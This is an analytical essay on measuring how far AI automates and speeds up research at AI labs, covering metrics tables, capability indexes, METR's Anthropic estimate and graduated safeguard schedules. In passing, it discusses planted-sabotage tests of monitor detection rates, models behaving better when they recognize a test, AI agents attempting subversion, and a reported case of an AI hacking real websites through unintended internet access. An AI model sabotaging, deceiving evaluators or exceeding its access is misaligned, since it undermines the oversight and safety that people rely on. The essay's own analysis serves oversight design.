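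700 ÷ 2 × 5% = 17.5 lines' worth, and 700 ÷ 2 × 20% = 70 lines' worth.

AI then contributes between 15% and 41% of the value, and the engineer's total useful output rises by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.7. This case is pessimistic because a lot of AI's code replaces code that people used to write. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code.

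A more basic problem for graduated safeguards is that code share indicates little about how closely people supervise AI. One engineer might dictate every function to an agent, while another hands over a week-long project and looks only at the result. AI writes all the code in both cases, but the second needs far more monitoring. Anthropic also expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI's code is as good as theirs. Code share would then stay at 100%, even if the agents became more independent.

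### A wider set of metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies to use in combination. Companies would have to collect most of them. Governments could receive some of the sensitive ones confidentially, and outside researchers could estimate a few from public sources.

| Metric | What it captures | Who could collect it | How it misleads |
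|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tests | Whether AI could do research tasks | Companies, outside evaluators | Tests are tidier than real research and can leak into training data |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Companies, outside researchers | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Planted sabotage | How often oversight catches an AI instructed to misbehave | Companies | Says nothing about unprompted behavior |
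| Misalignment tests | Tendencies to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Companies, outside evaluators | Models may recognize a test and behave better |
| Computing efficiency | How much less computing power the same score takes each year | Companies, possibly pooled across the industry | The cause of the gain stays unclear |
| Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and reported speedups | Companies, with outside help on design | People misjudge their own speed |
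| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in launching runs or dividing computing power | Companies, governments in confidence | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Time on direct research against time directing and checking AI | Companies, with outside software | Misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
| Defects in AI's work | Errors, and whether review caught them | Companies | Existing checks may suit human errors better |
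| Subversion incidents | Attempts to sabotage or deceive in real work | Companies, governments in confidence | Leaves out attempts nobody detected |
| Headcount and performance | How many researchers remain and how unequal their output is | Companies, partly outsiders | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Computing power by use | Growth in the company's own use of agents | Companies, governments in confidence, partly outsiders | Customer demand changes the split too |
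| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies, governments in confidence | Bigger training runs and chip prices move it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Capital share is among the easiest metrics to collect, because companies already record their spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $800 million on computing power for research and $200 million on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 1,600 ÷ 1,800, or 89%, although AI does no more of the research than before. If the price of computing halves instead, the share falls to 400 ÷ 600, or 67%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading capital share alongside the breakdown of computing power by use. In the first case, the breakdown would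 show that the extra money went to training rather than to the company's own agents.

Time use is a more direct measure. Software, probably with AI's help, would sort what researchers have on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting agents and reviewing their output. A large shift toward prompting and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours spent on review would measure how much oversight people perform. But a drop in review time, say from ten hours a week to four, could mean either that the agents have become more reliable or that the researchers have stopped reading carefully. The defects metric helps to distinguish these, since careless review should let more errors through to production. Checking whether researchers still understand what they approve needs a separate audit.

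The number of subversion incidents a company records depends on how often its AI agents attempt subversion and how often monitoring catches them. Suppose agents make 100 attempts in one year and monitoring catches 30% of them, so the company records 30 incidents. The next year the agents make only 60 attempts, but better monitoring catches 80%, so the company records 48. The count rises by 60% even though the agents misbehaved less. If a company's duties grew with the raw count, it would have a reason to monitor less carefully. The company can roughly correct the count by planting sabotage to measure its detection rate, then dividing recorded incidents by that rate to estimate the number of attempts. The accuracy of this estimate depends on whether real subversion is as easy to catch as the planted kind.

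A company could realistically miss some of what its AI does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, cites an evaluation in which the company's AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Test scores also need careful reading. The same report introduced CoBench, a test of whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company's best internal model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff. Anthropic had removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably, so 62.8% is not the share of the research that the new model can do. If Anthropic had removed half the original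 problems, and the new model could solve all of those, it would score about 81% on the full set. Diagnosing a known problem is also only one part of a researcher's job.

Surveys can cover every kind of task. They can also reach more people than the 16 in Anthropic's February survey. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and polled another 130 employees in March 2026. In the later poll, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. But a larger sample would not correct a mistake that most respondents share. Chan and colleagues add that people may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

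Many of the 14 metrics also lag behind events. Permission lists are a useful exception, at least where companies enforce them, because someone has to grant a permission before an agent can use it. For example, a new rule allowing agents to start large training runs without approval would be an early warning that doesn't depend on an estimate.

### One level from many ratings

A graduated scheme has to turn these observations into something a rule can refer to. The simplest approach is to rate the tasks and combine the ratings, but the result depends heavily on how the ratings are combined. An imaginary laboratory, with one invented rating for each of Epoch AI's six categories, illustrates this.

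| Category | Rating | Share of working hours before AI | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| Design | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Build | 4 | 45% | 15% |
| Run | 3 | 15% | 10% |
| Analyze | 3 | 15% | 20% |
| Communicate | 4 | 10% | 5% |

The plain average is 17 ÷ 6, or 2.83. Weighting by hours gives a higher level, because coding takes up so much time:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.45 × 4) + (0.15 × 3) + (0.15 × 3) + (0.10 × 4) = 3.35.

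Weighting the categories by importance gives a level of 2.40. Using the level of the least automated essential category instead gives 1, because people still make nearly all the decisions about what to work on.

Suppose the laboratory's agents first take over coding completely, which raises "build" from 4 to 5. Later, AI also starts to lead in choosing research directions, which raises "decide" from 1 to 4.

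| Method | At first | After coding is autonomous | After AI also leads decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Weighted by hours | 3.35 | 3.80 | 3.95 |
| Weighted by importance | 2.40 | 2.55 | 3.45 |
| Least automated essential category | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second change is probably the more dangerous, yet it barely raises the level weighted by hours. Chan and colleagues warn that a laboratory could automate most of its research while a single human task still limits its pace, and that automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics. Setting the level by the least automated essential category would detect this. But that method would miss the automation of coding entirely, even though agents that write all the code without supervision have many more chances to tamper with it. A company could also keep its level at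 1 by having one person sign off on decisions that AI has in effect already made.

Nobody can observe importance, though it seems a natural compromise as a basis for the weights. Someone would have to choose them, and a company that wanted lighter duties would argue that whatever AI does best matters least. Hours can be measured, but current hours can give a misleading result. The example uses the hours each category took before AI. Suppose the laboratory used current hours instead, and autonomous coding cut the time people spend on "build" from 45 hours in every hundred to 5. Only 60 hours of human work would remain, coding would have a much smaller weight, and the measured level would fall from 3.35 to 3.00 even though the laboratory had automated more of its work.

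Averages also hide how the work is distributed. A laboratory where AI does half the work autonomously and is marginal in the other half averages 3, and so does one where AI collaborates closely with people on everything, but the first needs much more monitoring of its agents. Publishing the share of work at each level shows the difference, and Anthropic's 26% is a figure of this type. These shares still depend on how the work is weighted. In the imaginary laboratory at the start, AI leads 55% of the work when it is weighted by hours and 20% when it is weighted by importance.

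It makes sense to track at least two numbers. The first is the share of work rated level 4 or above, with each task weighted by the hours it took before AI, and it would be used to set duties such as monitoring and logging. The second is the rating of the least automated essential task, which would serve as a warning that the last human bottleneck is disappearing. Neither would replace a direct estimate of how fast capabilities are improving.

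### When the tasks themselves change

Holding the hours fixed at their pre-AI level works only while the list of tasks stays the same. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarizes the main results. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems might share their findings in other ways, and the task would then disappear without anyone automating it. New tasks also appear, such as checking the logs of a hundred agents.

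If the imaginary laboratory replaces "communicate" on its list with "check the agents' work", rated 1, its average falls from 2.83 to 2.33 (14 ÷ 6), even with the same AI on the same day. If some duty began at 2.5, the laboratory could avoid it by changing the list.

New work that people would not have done without AI can also raise the level misleadingly. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without AI, probably nobody would have done it. If a team of ten did all its usual work by hand in the month when an agent finished such a cleanup, the people would have done 10 person-months of work and the agent 48. AI would then have done 83% of the work without taking over any existing task. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done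 by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

Excluding new work entirely goes too far, because the four years of fixes still changed Anthropic's systems, and someone should have been monitoring that work. New work should count for monitoring purposes but be reported separately when judging how far AI has replaced people.

Statisticians who track consumer prices have a similar problem when people stop buying some of the goods in their basket, and their solution would work here. On the day a company changes its task list, it would rate both the old and new lists and carry the difference forward. The imaginary laboratory would add 0.5 to every later score, so that its level changed only when the work did. After several revisions, the adjustments could push a score past 5, and someone would have to reset the scale. The lists must also overlap enough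 for a meaningful comparison. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and a list of human tasks would then miss most of what was happening.

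## Measuring how much faster research goes

Testing the models the research produces avoids the problem of incomplete task lists, because the test doesn't depend on who did the work or how. If models improve more each year than they used to, research has accelerated. The hard parts are putting models from different years on one scale and working out why the pace changed.

### How a capabilities index works

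No single benchmark can show a trend over several years. A test that challenged the models of 2023 is trivial for those of 2026, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test that is hard today. A capabilities index solves this by combining many overlapping tests into one score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which adds private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

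The statistical method comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the version it used to combine several mathematics tests. Each AI model has an ability, θ. Each question has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

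A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the results at once. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, a 73% chance when its ability is one point higher, and a 95% chance when it is three points higher. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, but they don't affect estimates of acceleration because the rescaling stretches earlier and later progress equally.

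The formula also shows why easy tests stop being useful. When a model's ability rises from three points above a test's difficulty to four, its expected score rises only from 95% to 98%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. METR cautioned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to this ceiling. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

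To estimate acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to recent scores, then divides the second slope by the first. If a developer's best models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, progress is twice as fast.

Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Suppose it doubles every six months, from 1 hour to 4 in the first year and to 16 in the second. The yearly gain rises from 3 hours to 12, which looks like a fourfold acceleration, but the horizon doubles twice in each year, so there is no acceleration when progress is measured in doublings. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which counts doublings. "Twice as fast" on a capabilities index means gaining twice as many index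 points a year, which need not mean gaining twice as much useful ability.

Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed progress speeding up. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep and also started with a jump. Several smoothly bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test in which models have no outside tools and get five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have trained their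 models intensively.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The rate of improvement had therefore nearly doubled once already, at a time when AI agents could do very little research.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered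 unreleased models and staff surveys.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The published numbers supporting this conclusion come from AECI.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI slope since October 2025, against the earlier slope | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
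| The same comparison under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be because the number of models is limited and their scores are noisy, assuming the method is right. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how the estimate changes with the method. For example, reasonable analysts could disagree about which models to include and when the new period starts.

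Another choice is whether to allow for a sudden jump. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit quite well. Suppose the earlier pace was 15 points a year. A year at 1.9 times that pace adds 28.5 points, and a jump of 4 points followed by a year at 1.63 times that pace adds almost the same. But the first reading implies another 28.5 points the next year, while the second implies only about 24.5 unless there is another jump. Even with the jump, the redrawn graph shows considerable acceleration, though it is a quick check rather than a full analysis.

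The drop to 1.4 with all developers' models included is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other developers' earlier progress probably matters too, because if OpenAI's models were already improving quickly in 2024 and 2025, including them would make the earlier slope steeper and the measured speedup smaller. For a rule about what happens inside Anthropic, 1.9 is the more relevant figure, but the 1.4 result is a reason not to apply it to the whole industry.

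Press coverage made METR's finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried a report that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR said the link between those scores and wider real-world ability was uncertain.

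Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the link is weak. Naam converted ECI scores into the length of task that models should be able to complete 80% of the time, then compared the results with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The converted lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, they would not undermine an estimate of acceleration, because performance on real work could be improving just as fast from a lower starting point. But Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which is more damaging because it would mean the index exaggerates the pace of improvement as well as the level.

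### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Part of the reasoning is to rule out other causes. Training compute that grows threefold every year already contributes to the earlier slope, so compute could make the slope steeper only by growing faster, and METR was confident that this did not explain the acceleration. Similarly, Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, in which case hiring can't explain much of the change either.

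The process of elimination leaves several possible explanations besides AI, such as better training methods and more computing power for experiments. METR presumably had evidence for choosing among them, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders largely have to take it on trust.

The 80% figure applies to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first speedup, in late 2025. These could both be true if, for example, a new training method produced a burst of easy gains and AI kept the pace up as those gains ran out.

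The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same speedup from reasoning training a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents weren't good enough at the time.

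This is a serious objection to inferring the cause from the graph. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, as far as the sparse data show, so persistence alone is weak evidence that AI is causing the speedup. But the objection applies only to the public scores, and METR saw a lot of other evidence. It also doesn't explain what Anthropic's researchers gain from the agents that now do so much of their work, unless that help makes little difference to the pace.

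Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has sped up the researchers but gives it less of the credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress depends on both inputs:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

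If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. As a rough illustration, applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli also estimates AI's share at below half.

Some of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers so productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. The distinction still matters for safeguards, because a limit on computing power for experiments would slow progress much more if Tadepalli's account is right than if AI labor causes nearly all of the speedup.

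The share also changes the number that a rule would use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's doubling and its 80% into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This matches a calculation on the logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 if AI's share is 80%, and 2^0.44 ≈ 1.36 if it is 44%.

With an 80% share, METR's unsurprising values of 1.3 and 3 would become about 1.2 and 2.4. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that progress had accelerated but have little idea how much of the acceleration came from AI.

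### Why the slope is out of date

A slope fitted to a year of scores gives roughly the average pace over that year. Suppose a company's pace rose steadily from the old rate in October 2025 to three times that rate in October 2026. The fitted slope would be twice the old one, which matches the true pace in April 2026. By the time anyone published the estimate, the company would already be moving at three times its old pace. If the pace had instead jumped at the start and then faded, the same slope would overstate the current pace.

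The scores also lag behind the research. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But this is a forecast, and the slope of 1.9 would be the same whether or not it turned out to be right.

Using six months of scores instead of a year would make the estimate more current but much less precise. If new models keep arriving at the same rate, six months would include half as many models, which makes the slope about 1.4 times as uncertain. Those models would also be spread over half the time, which doubles the uncertainty, for a combined increase of about 2.8 times. If most of the uncertainty in METR's figure comes from the recent year, the interval for a six-month version would be wide enough to include no acceleration.

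### Google's steady trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

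The company's emphasis had changed by the end of November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. An index can rise at a steady rate while AI contributes more and more of the gains, provided that other sources of progress contribute less. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Six models a year that each add 2.5 points raise the index as much as three that each add 5.

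Google's pace may also have actually changed in the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October report is stronger evidence about acceleration because it refers to a measured trend. It also shows why METR's result for Anthropic can't be assumed to hold for the other developers, even those whose AI writes most of the code.

### Experiments on individual developers

An experiment can test the effect of AI more directly than a trend can. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

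The tools improved quickly, so METR started again that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports over 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

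METR's study ran into trouble because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and METR had made the study less attractive by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

A small invented example shows how much this can distort the result. A developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI:

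All ten tasks: 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 47%.

Without the tenth task: 18 hours by hand and 18 hours with AI, a saving of 0%.

Some developers also failed to finish the tasks METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. These problems get worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to leave the experiment. METR is considering running shorter and better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI.

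### What workers report about themselves

Surveys avoid the problem of persuading people to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed and value, because the two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

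The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. One of these questions covered three dates, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. In METR's first experiment, developers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that finding, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have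 been unusually keen on AI.

The survey is still more useful than a simple question about speed. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they put the question to managers or productivity specialists more than to individual researchers. It would also like to repeat the survey with the same people to check their forecasts against what they later report.

### From productivity to the rate of progress

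Even a perfect measure of individual productivity would not give a company's rate of progress. An example in Anthropic's policy helps explain why. It assumes that training compute and algorithms each improve 3-fold in a normal year, a combined gain of 9-fold, so doubling the rate of progress takes an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If training compute still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

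Better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as on labor, and Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally. In this model, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of researcher productivity, so tripling progress takes a 9-fold gain in productivity. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a 4- to 9-fold gain, and perhaps a 10-fold gain after several months, once the easiest discoveries have been made.

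The next table applies the same two steps to some of the reported productivity gains. This illustration assumes that computing power grows as it normally would and ignores the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

| Gain in researcher productivity | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (lowest median for value in METR's survey) | 1.18 times | 1.09 times |
| 2 times (highest median for value in METR's survey) | 1.41 times | 1.21 times |
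| 4 times (median in Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times (top of Cotra's range) | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times (informal reports from Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra) | 3.46 times | 2.23 times |

So workers can honestly report that AI has doubled the value of their work even when progress has sped up by only a fifth. Most of the survey's respondents also worked outside the leading AI companies, so they may have had weaker models and less computing power than people inside them.

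The conversion depends heavily on the assumptions. With the exponent of 0.55 for labor in Tadepalli's formula, tripling algorithmic progress takes a productivity gain of about 7.4 times instead of 9. If experiments were a much tighter bottleneck, no realistic gain would be enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speedup at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims of such a bottleneck, but that computing power could still become one later. This inference is sound only if AI labor caused most of the speedup, which nostalgebraist disputes.

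A productivity gain also needs an exact definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as one that would leave a company indifferent between its staff having AI and its staff having no AI but being able to do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing that much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implied a more than twofold gain, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. By the table's arithmetic, a twofold gain gives a rate of progress of 1.21, and a fourfold gain gives 1.5.

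### How precise the measures are

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a rough idea of how many steps a schedule of duties could have. If a schedule had steps at 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, an estimate of 1.9 would put a company between the third and fourth steps. But if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches METR's interval, the chance that the company's true rate is between those steps is only about 32%. There is a 37% chance that it has already passed 2 and a 30% chance that it is still below 1.75. These figures leave out disagreements about method, which would spread the chances further.

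Changes over time are also hard to detect. If two estimates each had this much error and the errors were independent, the second would have to be about 1.55 times the first before anyone could be 95% confident of a real increase. A company with a first estimate of 1.9 would need a second of about 2.95. The required increase is probably somewhat smaller, because both estimates would use the same baseline and share its errors.

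With current measures, analysts can distinguish the old pace from a doubling with reasonable confidence, at least when they agree on the method, but they can't distinguish a 1.75-fold speedup from a doubling. If safeguard steps were based on acceleration alone, each would have to be set at about 1.5 times the one before, for example at 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5 times the earlier rate. Steps based only on the acceleration caused by AI would have to be even further apart.

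## Turning a measurement into a level of duty

METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A schedule of duties has to turn an estimate this rough into definite instructions for a company's staff. The simplest schedule has one threshold, while the most finely graduated increases duties with every increase in the estimate. The schedules that people have written for AI research fall in between, with two or three levels.

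### Anthropic's levels in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research and a checkpoint below them that was easier to test.

| Level | What a model could do | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Aim to be at or near the ASL-3 security standard, report on its progress, start testing for the thresholds above |
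| AI R&D-4 | All the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Meet the ASL-3 security standard, and argue in writing that it had made the risk from models with misaligned goals acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | Meet at least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably write a similar argument |

The ASL-3 standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights, and ASL-4 would have added protection against states. The duties got stricter as models became more capable, but they didn't always match the danger. Anthropic noted in May 2025 that the threat at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, not from theft. The security standard did little to prevent such sabotage, so the written argument was the more important duty at this level.

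Anthropic also put the burden of proof on itself. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It expected that this might mean applying the stronger safeguards for a long time to models that hadn't been shown to be close to the threshold.

Both features are now gone. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a single threshold that either of two conditions can meet. The condition about replacing people now concerns the entire research staff instead of an entry-level researcher. A model that could do every junior researcher's job but no senior one's would have triggered new duties in 2025, but today it would trigger them only if progress had also doubled. The burden of proof has changed too, since the threshold now counts as met when Anthropic determines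 that it is.

That second change may matter more than the loss of a level, because the evidence is often unclear. AI News, a trade publication, reported that Anthropic had run into a "zone of ambiguity", in which models seemed to approach thresholds but nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. Such ambiguity led to the stronger safeguards under the 2025 rule, but under the current rule it can leave the existing safeguards unchanged.

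Anthropic has said that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible, which leaves room for a return to several levels. An earlier threshold is not necessarily easier to measure. One set at 1.5 times the old rate of progress would come before the present one but be just as hard to measure. A test made of software tasks of a fixed length is much easier to score, but it shows less about how AI affects the pace of research. The old checkpoint was both earlier and easier to measure than the present threshold.

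A threshold set early can require safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that these abilities didn't need the ASL-3 standard after all, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only led to more testing and faster preparation. A false alarm like this is easier to accept if the early duties are light.

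### Thresholds as deadlines

Outside the companies, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. A developer reaches the lower threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power.

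This definition has a simple consequence. Suppose AI multiplies the useful work of everyone on the staff by *u*. Without AI, the full staff does 1 unit of work. With AI, half the staff does *u* ÷ 2. Losing the AI is worse than losing half the staff when:

1 < *u* ÷ 2, which means *u* > 2.

So a developer crosses the lower threshold when AI more than doubles the value of its researchers' work, or sooner if the developer would lay off its least productive people. By the earlier conversion, doubling productivity makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, so this threshold should come well before Anthropic's. In Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll, the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain. Even if the staff overestimated by a factor of two, the company would have been about at the lower threshold.

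AI agents would cross the higher threshold if they could improve themselves or other systems, within about a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to make these improvements with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, a developer should be telling its government quickly about new catastrophic risks and have security that can withstand very well-resourced attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for this threshold because a developer may be unable to tell whether a gradual trend will continue. They also think AI may never cross it.

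They call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action. Developers are meant to strengthen control and security gradually as automation increases, and to finish before they reach the threshold. Outsiders can then reasonably ask at that point whether the work is done. However, there is no rule for how much a developer should have done halfway there.

### Three rules in symbols

Such a rule needs a measured level and a share of duty. Let *x* be the estimated acceleration, where 1 is the old rate of progress. Let *D* be the share of the full duty that applies, from 0 to 1.

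| Rule | Share of duty | Illustrative version |
|---|---|---|
| Step | *D* = 0 if *x* < *T*, and 1 if *x* ≥ *T* | *T* = 2 |
| Banded | *D* = *d*ₖ if *x* lies between *T*ₖ and *T*ₖ₊₁, where each *d*ₖ is larger than the one before | Nothing below 1.5, half from 1.5, everything from 2.3 |
| Linear | *D* = (*x* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*), but never below 0 or above 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 3 |

No developer uses any of these versions. The banded version sets its boundaries a factor of about 1.5 apart, roughly as close as current measurements allow. In the linear version, the duty starts as soon as progress exceeds its old rate and reaches its full level at three times that rate.

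For METR's estimate of 1.9, the linear rule gives:

(1.9 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.45, or 45% of the full duty.

The ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give 25% and 90% of the full duty. Under the step rule, the estimate of 1.9 gives no duty, but values in the interval give either no duty or the full duty. Under the banded rule, the estimate gives half the duty, and values in the interval give between half and all of it.

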